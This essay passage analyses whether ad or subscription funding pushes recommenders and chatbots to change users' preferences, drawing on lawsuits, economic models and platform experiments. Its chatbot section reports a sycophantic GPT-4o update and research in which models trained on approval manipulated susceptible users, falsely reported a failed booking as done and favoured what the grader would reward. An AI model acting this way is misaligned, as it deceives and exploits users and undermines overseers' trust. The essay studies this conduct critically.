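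In February 2024, six users filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. They alleged that the company used game-like features to trap people in a cycle of paying and swiping. Match called the suit ridiculous and said that its business doesn't depend on advertising or engagement metrics, and that it tries to get people off its apps and onto dates. Not depending on advertising would clear the company only if advertising were the only reason to keep people swiping.

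In a newer suit, a user alleges that Match.com advertises its "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they cost extra (Varona, 2026, *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*). If that is true, the company misled customers about a price, which has little to do with compulsive use or preferences.

Researchers have done more work on games that are free to download and sell items inside the game. Many of these games sell loot boxes, packages with random contents. David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed more than 7,000 players in 2018 and found that those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. In 2021, James Close and colleagues combined data from several surveys and found that about 5% of loot-box buyers supplied half of the revenue, and that heavy spending went with problem gambling rather than with high income. A company that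 maximizes sales would have a reason to find these heavy spenders and keep them playing.

Neither study shows which came first. Loot boxes may create a taste for gambling, or they may attract people who already have one.

In 2017, the US patent office granted Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, a patent on a system for choosing opponents. The system could match a novice with an expert who used a weapon that was for sale, so that the novice would want to buy it. After a purchase, it could place the player in matches where the weapon worked especially well. Activision said it had not used the system in any game, so the patent isn't evidence of harm. But it shows that people could deliberately design a recommender to change what users want with no advertiser involved. Removing advertising therefore wouldn't remove the managers' part in the problem.

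### Chatbots that learn from approval

Developers often train chatbots, which aren't recommenders in the usual sense, on a behavioral proxy such as whether people approve of their answers. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, and OpenAI's income came mostly from subscriptions and from businesses that paid to use its models.

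In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. It said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

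The optimization explanation fits this well, since OpenAI added a plausible proxy for benefit and training exploited its weakness. But managers also had a choice. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior seemed slightly off, while the measurements and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and later called that the wrong decision. Competition for users could also have encouraged it.

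Flattery can mislead people without changing their preferences. A person who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may believe it and keep the same goals. Months of constant agreement might make someone less willing to hear criticism, which would be a change in what they want, but the update didn't last long enough to show this.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models learned harmful ways to get it, such as encouraging a user to act on an addiction or claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

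When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize those users from what they wrote and manipulated them, but treated the others normally. This resembles the simulated recommender that polarized partisans and left the centrist alone. A company could therefore test its chatbot on ordinary users and find nothing wrong. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, sometimes helped and sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

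As with the simulated feeds, the researchers decided how the users would respond, and real people may be less willing to reward a chatbot for bad advice. The experiment also measured the models' behavior, not changes in anyone's preferences. But it shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation even when no revenue is involved.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied whether training teaches models to care about the score itself (Højmark et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They took successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They taught each snapshot that the grader, which scores the model's answers, would reward something different from what its users or developers wanted. Later snapshots were more inclined to favor what the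 grader would reward.

If this happens in training on user ratings, a model could learn to pursue high ratings even when they conflict with what the user needs. But the researchers deliberately created the conflict, and a model that puts its grader first would still need a way to influence real people. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a metric can shape a model's behavior than that the behavior can change users.

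### The dispute over ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free version and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that ads would be separate from answers and would not influence them, and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. It also said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, responded in February by pledging to keep Claude free of ads and running Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping sales pitches into personal advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out ads of that kind. He also defended advertising as a way to serve people who can't pay.

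In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers would give a company a reason to maximize how long people use the chatbot and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic accepted that some forms of advertising are better than others, but argued that these incentives tend to grow once a company depends on ad revenue.

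Both companies have a financial interest in the matter. OpenAI has to pay to serve a large number of free users, while Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers and was advertising its own product.

OpenAI's promise to keep advertisers out of the answers would prevent the most blatant abuse, but it doesn't determine how the company trains the model. A chatbot with no advertiser influence could still learn to flatter people so that they come back. OpenAI's statement about time spent is more relevant, but outsiders can't easily check it, and the company could train for return visits instead.

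Anthropic's argument about incentives is sound but incomplete, because subscription companies also want people to return, and ChatGPT's flattering update came before its ads. Keeping ads out therefore removes one reason to train for engagement but doesn't solve the problem of learning from approval. To measure how much the ads matter, researchers could run the same tests for flattery and clinging behavior on ChatGPT models from before and after the ads began, and on models from companies without ads, although these models would also differ in many ways besides funding.

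### Networks with neither ads nor strong ranking

If familiar harms appear on a network with neither advertising nor a strong optimizer, something else must be able to cause them. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated such a network in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). Language models played the users, with political identities and backgrounds drawn from a survey of American voters. They could post, repost and follow one another. Half of each feed came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere on the network, where widely reposted items were more likely to be selected. No system learned what would hold a particular user's attention.

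The simulated users still sorted themselves into partisan groups. A few accounts got most of the attention, and users with more extreme views tended to get more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg trace this to a loop between reposting and following. Users repost what provokes them, and others see those posts and follow their authors, so more provocative posts circulate in the network.

They also tried six changes to the design. A purely chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme accounts. Other changes, such as hiding follower counts, had little effect.

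The simulation has two weaknesses. Language models learn from text that people wrote on real platforms, so the simulated users may have picked up habits that engagement ranking encouraged. Showing popular reposts more often is also a crude kind of ranking, though this problem persisted in a different form when the feed was chronological.

Mastodon consists of many independently run servers, mostly supported by donations, and shows posts in chronological order. *Flocking to Mastodon* (He, Zia et al., 2023) followed people who joined it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and found that their posts were toxic about half as often on Mastodon as on Twitter. Both explanations would predict this, since Mastodon has neither ads nor a strong optimizer. Stricter moderators, a friendlier audience or newcomers' good manners could explain it equally well.

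Bluesky has no ads either, and it lets users choose among feeds built by other users. Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet studied about five million accounts up to May 2024. A small number of accounts got much of the attention, as on larger networks, and few people used the custom feeds. Most of the news users shared came from center-left sources, but users discussing Israel and the Palestinians split into two opposed groups. Many of these users had left Twitter together and presumably brought their opinions with them.

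These findings are evidence against the view that partisan clustering or unequal attention requires advertising or a strong optimizer. They don't rule out either explanation of preference shift, because they don't show anyone's preferences changing. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users kept the political identities they started with, and Quelle and Bovet studied what people posted and whom they interacted with. Networks without ads or a strong optimizer can provide a baseline. If people on Bluesky drift into narrower interests just by following one another, then only the additional drift on a service like Instagram could be due to its ads or its optimizer.

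## Whether subscriptions would remove the incentive

Lanier and Substack both want people to pay for services they now get free. Economists argue that this should make a feed less harmful if people take the harm into account when they decide whether to pay. Their argument is strongest for content that people find hard to leave but that makes them worse off.

### How a fee can make harmful content unprofitable

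*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) examines why people spend so much time on content that seems to harm them. In the model, a platform chooses the share of harmful content in its feed. This content lowers a user's well-being but makes each further minute more tempting, as an ugly argument in the comments might. The experiment that hid toxic posts supports this premise, since hiding them cut average time on Facebook by roughly 10% (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025, *Essays on Economics of Media*).

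Each user chooses how much time *q* to spend on content. Write *u*(*q*, *h*) for what the user gets out of it, *w* for the value of an hour spent elsewhere, and *a* for the minutes of ads that come with each minute of content. The most that a user can gain is

*v*(*h*, *a*) = the maximum over *q* of [*u*(*q*, *h*) − *w*(1 + *a*)*q*].

The higher *v* is, the more people join. If *N* people join, their total time on content is *Q* = *Nq*, and a little more harmful content changes it in two ways:

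change in *Q* = *N* × (extra time per user) − *q* × (number of users who leave).

A platform that sells ads at a price *p* earns *p* × *a* × *Q*. It therefore gains from harmful content whenever the extra time outweighs the departures, unless the content costs too much or scares off advertisers. (The model allows for this by letting *p* depend on *h*.)

A platform that charges a fee *τ* and shows no ads earns *τ* × *N*, which doesn't include time spent. Harmful content lowers *v*, so the company has to either cut its fee or lose subscribers, and the extra minutes bring in no revenue to offset the loss.

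Suppose that 100 people use a harmless feed for an hour a day and that ads bring in a cent for each minute a person spends on it. If harmful posts drove ten people away but kept the other 90 for 75 minutes, ad revenue would rise from $60 to $67.50 a day. Now suppose that the same service charged a fee instead, and that each of the 100 would pay $12 a month for the harmless feed but only $10 for the harmful one. Harmful posts would then cut revenue from $1,200 to $1,000 a month.

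| Source of revenue | Harmless feed | Feed with harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $60 a day | $67.50 a day |
| Subscriptions | $1,200 a month | $1,000 a month |
| Subscriptions, if other people's extra activity is worth $3 to each subscriber | $1,200 a month | $1,300 a month |

The last row is an exception that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues derive in an online appendix. On a social network, people may pay more when others are more active. If harmful posts start conversations that are worth $3 a month to each subscriber, the company can charge $12 − $2 + $3 = $13. Under their Result 6, a subscription platform can profit from harmful content if the content raises total activity and the platform has many subscribers who are not too sensitive to price.

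Write *S* for the number of subscribers and *c* for the platform's costs. At the most profitable level of harmful content, provided it is above zero and below the maximum,

(∂*τ*/∂*h*) × (*S* + *τ* ∂*S*/∂*τ*) + *τ* ∂*S*/∂*h* = ∂*c*/∂*h*.

Here ∂*τ*/∂*h* is how much the company can raise its fee, as harmful content increases, while keeping total activity the same. The bracket is what it earns from each extra dollar on the fee: a dollar from every subscriber, minus the fees of those who leave over the price. The next term is negative, because it counts the fees of people whom the content itself drives away. In words,

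revenue from the higher fee − fees lost because of the harm = added cost.

Without network effects, and ignoring costs, the company would already have raised its fee to the point where a further increase would bring in nothing more. The bracketed term would then be zero, and harmful content could only lose the company money. With network effects, the company keeps its fee below that point to attract more activity, so it still has something to gain from a higher fee.

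In the example, subscribers lose $2 and gain $3, so the posts are "harmful" only in their direct effect. But people may also pay more for a busier network because staying away from it is more unpleasant. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this fear of missing out. A company could then charge more for a busier network even if all its members would be happier had it stayed quiet.

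The appendix also shows that an ad-funded platform may profit from promoting some harmful posts while publicly deleting others, because users may like to see rules enforced. Visible moderation is therefore weak evidence about which posts the ranking promotes.

### Subscribers whose tastes change

The 2024 model assumes that what people enjoy is fixed. The company adjusts the feed without telling anyone, but users who enjoy it less become less willing to pay. This protection can fail if the feed changes what they enjoy, as in a monthly version of the ten-recommendation example.

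Suppose a subscription costs $12 a month, and each subscriber decides ten times whether to renew. Anyone who cancels is gone for good. The service can build its feed around item A or item B. After each month of A, 90% of the remaining subscribers renew, and their tastes stay the same. B is less welcome at first, and only 80% renew after the first month. But that month changes what the remaining subscribers want, and from then on 97% of them renew each time. The expected number of renewals per subscriber is

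A every month: 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.9

B every month: 0.8 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97⁹) ≈ 7.0.

Over ten renewal dates, at $12 per renewal, A brings in about $70 and B about $84. A system trained only to win the next renewal would choose A. B's total revenue passes A's at the fifth renewal, so to choose B, the system must be trained on results further into the future than it was with clicks. B brings in more over the ten dates as long as the changed subscribers renew more than about 93% of the time.

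The company did lose more subscribers at first, when renewals fell from 90% to 80%. After that, the people deciding whether to pay already wanted B. In January, Dana might have been appalled by a feed full of survivalist videos, but her objection could cost the company money only until her tastes changed. An annual plan would protect her even less, because her tastes might have changed long before her first chance to cancel.

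Subscriptions make fewer kinds of influence profitable than advertising does, because people who resent a habit may well cancel, even if the habit makes them use the service more. People who are content with the tastes a recommender has given them don't have that reason to cancel. Subscriptions should therefore discourage compulsive use more than they discourage preference shifts.

Some economic models already let past use affect later payments. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI services that decide, for each question, whether to show an ad with the answer. Answers without ads add to a user's "experience", which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. In the paper's simulations, showing many ads earned more at first but slowed the growth of subscriptions, and removing the ads later didn't fully make up for it.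 A company therefore has good reason to think beyond today's ad revenue. But it profits whether "experience" in the model means that users have learned what the service is worth or that they have come to want different things.

### Who notices the harm?

Even if people's tastes are fixed, a subscription fee protects them only if they recognize the harm. Banchio and colleagues divide users into "rational" ones, who consider the effects of harmful content when choosing a platform, and "naive" ones, who don't. In their model, platforms earn more when users stay longer.

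Suppose the ad-funded platform in the earlier example has no competitors, and that harmful posts drive away all its rational users while naive users stay for 75 minutes instead of 60. The platform gains from the posts if more than 80 of its 100 users are naive. With fewer than 80, it earns more from a harmless feed that everyone uses.

Competition doesn't reliably help. A rival gives rational users somewhere else to go, so a dominant platform has to show less harmful content to keep them. It may decide that keeping them isn't worth it and show the naive users who remain as much harmful content as it can. The rational users don't gain much either, because the rival knows that they have no good alternative. Banchio and colleagues conclude that making it easier to switch platforms can't improve users' welfare when few of them are rational. This weakens the hope that a better service would win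 if people could leave Facebook more easily.

The platforms in this model don't charge fees, so it doesn't test subscriptions. But the distinction weakens the case for them, because naive users would pay as much for a harmful feed as for a harmless one, and a subscription company would lose nothing by showing them the harmful one. It would still have less reason to do so than an ad-funded company, because the extra minutes wouldn't bring in money directly.

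*If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) compares a free platform that chooses how addictive to be with a rival that charges a fee. Bhargava finds that the paid service can compete under standard conditions but struggles when people want to use the same platform as everyone else.

This doesn't show that charging a fee makes a company behave well, because the model sets the paid service's addictiveness at zero by assumption. The model's description of users even suggests a reason to doubt the assumption. A user's value for the free platform is

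*Q* − *δa*(*x* − *κ*),

where *Q* is now the value of the content, *a* is the addictiveness of the design and *δ* is how strongly people react to it. The number *x* runs from 0 for the most susceptible users to 1 for the most averse, and *κ* marks the person who is indifferent. For anyone with *x* below *κ*, a more addictive design raises the value of the service. If a paid service could offer the same design, those users would pay more for it. Whether this would be profitable depends on how many other people it put off.

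*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) finds that users are worse off with advertising than with subscriptions. But in its model, the harm comes from the ads, because some users underestimate how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good.

Suppose half of all tents would suit Dana, and ads make all of those and half of the rest look right for her. A tent that looks right then has a two in three chance of suiting her. If she thinks ads never mislead, she will be certain the tent suits her and pay too much for it. The seller can then raise the price, which more careful shoppers also have to pay.

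A subscription without ads would prevent this harm. But the ad changes Dana's belief about a tent, not how much she values camping. The model also holds fixed the time people spend on the platform, so it doesn't include a feed that learns to keep them there longer. It supports a strong case against misleading advertising, but that is a different problem from a recommender that changes preferences.

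### Polarizing articles at a European newspaper

If the argument for fees is right, the content that holds people's attention isn't always the content that makes them pay. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, tested this at a major European newspaper whose website showed about five ads per page and charged about $35 a month for full access. The study followed 119,913 registered users over 40 weeks in the late 2010s, during which the newspaper published 62,801 articles.

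A language model scored each article from 1 to 5 for us-versus-them language. A neutral report on a policy debate would score 1, while an article that framed the same debate as elites against ordinary citizens would score 5. Yan and Miller counted articles that scored 4 or higher as highly polarizing, and only 4.8% of the articles did.

People who choose to read polarizing articles differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Yan and Miller therefore looked for changes in reading that had outside causes. In some weeks, the editors published more polarizing articles on a particular topic, and people who usually read about that topic came across more of them. Yan and Miller also used a national election, which increased interest in polarizing articles among readers in the newspaper's home country relative to readers in a neighboring country, who spoke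 the same language and saw the same website but weren't having an election.

| Effect of opening one more highly polarizing article in a week | Estimate from changes in what editors published | Estimate from the election |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the site | +11.6% | No clear effect |
| Weekly chance of subscribing | No clear effect | −1.6 percentage points |
| Weekly chance of canceling | No clear effect | Higher, by an uncertain amount |

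The drop of 1.6 points is hard to take literally, because only 0.63% of the users who hadn't yet subscribed did so in an average week, and a probability can't fall below zero. The margin of error puts the drop between about 0.4 and 2.8 points, so the true loss could be much smaller. It's safer to conclude that polarizing articles reduced the newspaper's subscriptions around the election than to rely on the exact figure. The effect on time is also uncertain, since it only just reached statistical significance.

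Yan and Miller estimate that one more click on a polarizing article cost the newspaper at least 59 times as much in lost subscriptions as it earned in ads. That estimate depends on the election result. Changes in what the editors published raised reading time without measurably affecting subscriptions, so at other times the newspaper could apparently have earned a little more from ads without losing subscriptions.

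Yan and Miller found that polarizing articles led readers to open more articles but not to spend longer on each one or visit on more days. Registered readers could be asked to subscribe after ten free articles in a month. Reaching that point raised purchases by about 10%, regardless of how polarizing the articles had been. The data can't show whether readers saw the polarizing articles as lower in quality, saw them as biased, or were simply reading them casually.

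This is the best evidence so far that advertising and subscriptions can reward different content on the same website. The newspaper didn't use a recommender, but one trained to sell subscriptions would presumably have learned to show fewer polarizing articles around the election than one trained to increase reading time.

But editors chose almost everything on the site. The only personalized part was a box near the bottom of the homepage, so the study provides evidence about revenue but very little about optimization. It also covers one newspaper with a reputation for balance, which probably attracts readers who want balance. On a partisan website, the same articles might sell subscriptions. The registered users accounted for only about 20% of visits and were probably more attached to the newspaper than most. The study measured what people read and bought, not whether they came to want different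 things.

### Hiding the ads on Facebook

A Facebook experiment comes closer to a recommender. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, reports on 1,810 American users recruited between June and December 2024. The participants installed a browser extension that only recorded their activity for the first six weeks. It then hid most ads from one group but left the posts alone, so Facebook's ranking still chose the rest of the feed.

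Before the experiment, about one item in eight in the participants' main feeds was an ad. The extension cut the share of ads people saw by 82%, but they spent only 6% more time on Facebook and looked at only 9% more posts and comments. The effect was still small after 19 weeks. People whose ads were hidden didn't ask for more money to give up Facebook for four weeks than people who still saw ads, which suggests they didn't value the service much more without ads.

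For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. These users clicked on fewer ads and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook. Targeted ads therefore seem to help keep people there, or at least to put them off less than random ones do.

The researchers used these results to simulate other ways of funding Facebook. An ad-free subscription service made about as much profit as the ad-funded one but left users worse off overall, because people react much more strongly to a price than to ads. This helps explain why platforms haven't switched on their own. It is also a reasonable objection to Lanier, since many people would prefer ads to a monthly bill.

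The comparison holds the quality of content constant, so it leaves out the main benefit that critics expect from subscriptions. In the earlier example, harmful posts cost each user $2 a month. If charging a fee led Facebook to remove such posts, users might be better off after all. The simulation also measures users' welfare by their own choices, which would miss any harm that naive users overlook and any change the feed had already made to their tastes.

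The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's interests changed. Finding no change would have been weak evidence anyway, because Facebook had no reason to rank posts differently for a few hundred people.

### Ad-free tiers

Meta sells its paid service in Europe as a way to avoid ads, not as a different way of ranking posts. A platform can remove ads without changing how it ranks posts. X, for example, inserts ads after ranking the posts, so it could leave them out.

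Meta could still choose to rank posts differently for people who pay. Researchers could test for this by creating pairs of accounts with the same history, buying a subscription for one account in each pair, and comparing their feeds over several months. Without evidence of a difference, it would be a mistake to assume that paying exempts subscribers from Meta's engagement ranking.

Few people may choose to pay for a service without ads. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a free service with ads alongside a paid one without them, about 17% of users paid, and the overall results hardly changed. If a single model ranked posts for everyone, it would learn mostly from the 83% who didn't pay. Ads still bring in over 97% of Meta's revenue, so the company would have little reason to build a separate ranking for subscribers.

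Combining subscriptions with ads can also create problems that neither has alone. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) distinguishes services such as *The New York Times*, which limits access for non-subscribers but shows ads to all readers, from services such as YouTube, which lets almost everyone watch but charges to remove ads. It finds that ad funding can weaken the incentive to invest in better content on both mixed and purely ad-funded services.

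Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, find a similar problem in a model of chatbot companies. A company that sells several plans has a reason to keep the middle ones mediocre, because a good cheap plan would tempt people away from the expensive one. Putting ads in the middle plans makes them less useful, so the company can charge more for an ad-free plan that hasn't improved. But ads can also pay for a useful free service for people who would otherwise get nothing.

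### Taxes and design rules

If a company can profit from changing people's tastes whether it sells advertising or subscriptions, regulators have to make this unprofitable or stop it directly. Most proposals target other things, such as the amount of advertising or the time people spend, so they affect people's tastes only indirectly.

A tax on ad revenue is the simplest option. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it can make consumers better off in their model, where the ads cause the harm. But it may not change how a platform ranks posts. In the example with 100 users, a 10% tax would cut daily revenue from $67.50 to $60.75 for the harmful feed and from $60 to $54 for the harmless one, so the harmful feed would still earn more. A higher tax might persuade the company to charge a fee instead, but a flat tax doesn't favor the harmless feed as long as the company stays with ads.

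A tax on time addresses the problem more directly. If the platform had to pay one cent for each minute a person spent there beyond an hour a day, it would owe $13.50 on the harmful feed (90 people × 15 minutes × 1 cent). That would leave it with $54, less than the $60 from the harmless feed. Bhargava proposes an "engagement tax" on the free platform, with the proceeds used to lower the price of the paid one. The subsidy is meant to help the paid service overcome the advantage of a large free network.

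But a tax on time would fall equally on a platform that kept people for 75 minutes with excellent documentaries. It would also do nothing about a subscription service that earns more by changing its users' tastes, and Bhargava's subsidy could help such a service grow.

Regulators could limit the ads themselves. In Ji and colleagues' model, consumers can do best under a moderate cap, because a complete ban removes money that would have paid for better service. US Senator Edward Markey has proposed a narrower rule that would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. Like the tax on ad revenue, these measures change how much a company earns from attention but don't determine what it trains its system to do.

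Rules about design apply regardless of how a company makes its money. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU law that regulates online platforms. According to Banchio and colleagues, the Commission pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay and push recommendations as features that could encourage compulsive use. Restricting infinite scroll and autoplay should help people who want to stop watching and can't. It would do less for people whose tastes have changed, because they will choose to play the next video themselves.

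Banchio and colleagues also use their model to assess other rules:

- Warning labels could make more users aware of the harm, which gives platforms a reason to show less harmful content. But a cleaner dominant platform also attracts more of the market, and that could discourage new competitors.
- Making it easier to move data or communicate between platforms helps only once enough users are aware of the harm. Otherwise, it can leave naive users on a platform that treats them worse.
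- Age limits, such as Australia's ban on social media accounts for people under 16, might also protect adults. If the young are more often naive, removing them raises the share of rational users among those who remain.

Banchio and colleagues therefore recommend combining these policies. That seems sensible, but the last point depends on a guess about who is naive. Their model, like the others, also takes people's tastes as given.

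A rule on how recommenders change tastes would have to cover the metric, the training horizon and how a company chooses between versions of its recommender. A regulator could require large platforms, including paid ones, to check, before adopting a new ranking, whether it changes what people choose outside the service. The check should last for months, because in the renewal example B looks worse than A until the fifth month. Platforms should also ask people at the start what changes they would welcome, so that a service that teaches someone to cook isn't treated like one that draws them into something they would have refused.

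Such a rule would also need a penalty large enough to deter the company. In the renewal example, B earns the company about $14 more per subscriber than A over ten months. If regulators caught one such case in ten, the fine would have to exceed about $140 per affected subscriber to make B less profitable than A on average.
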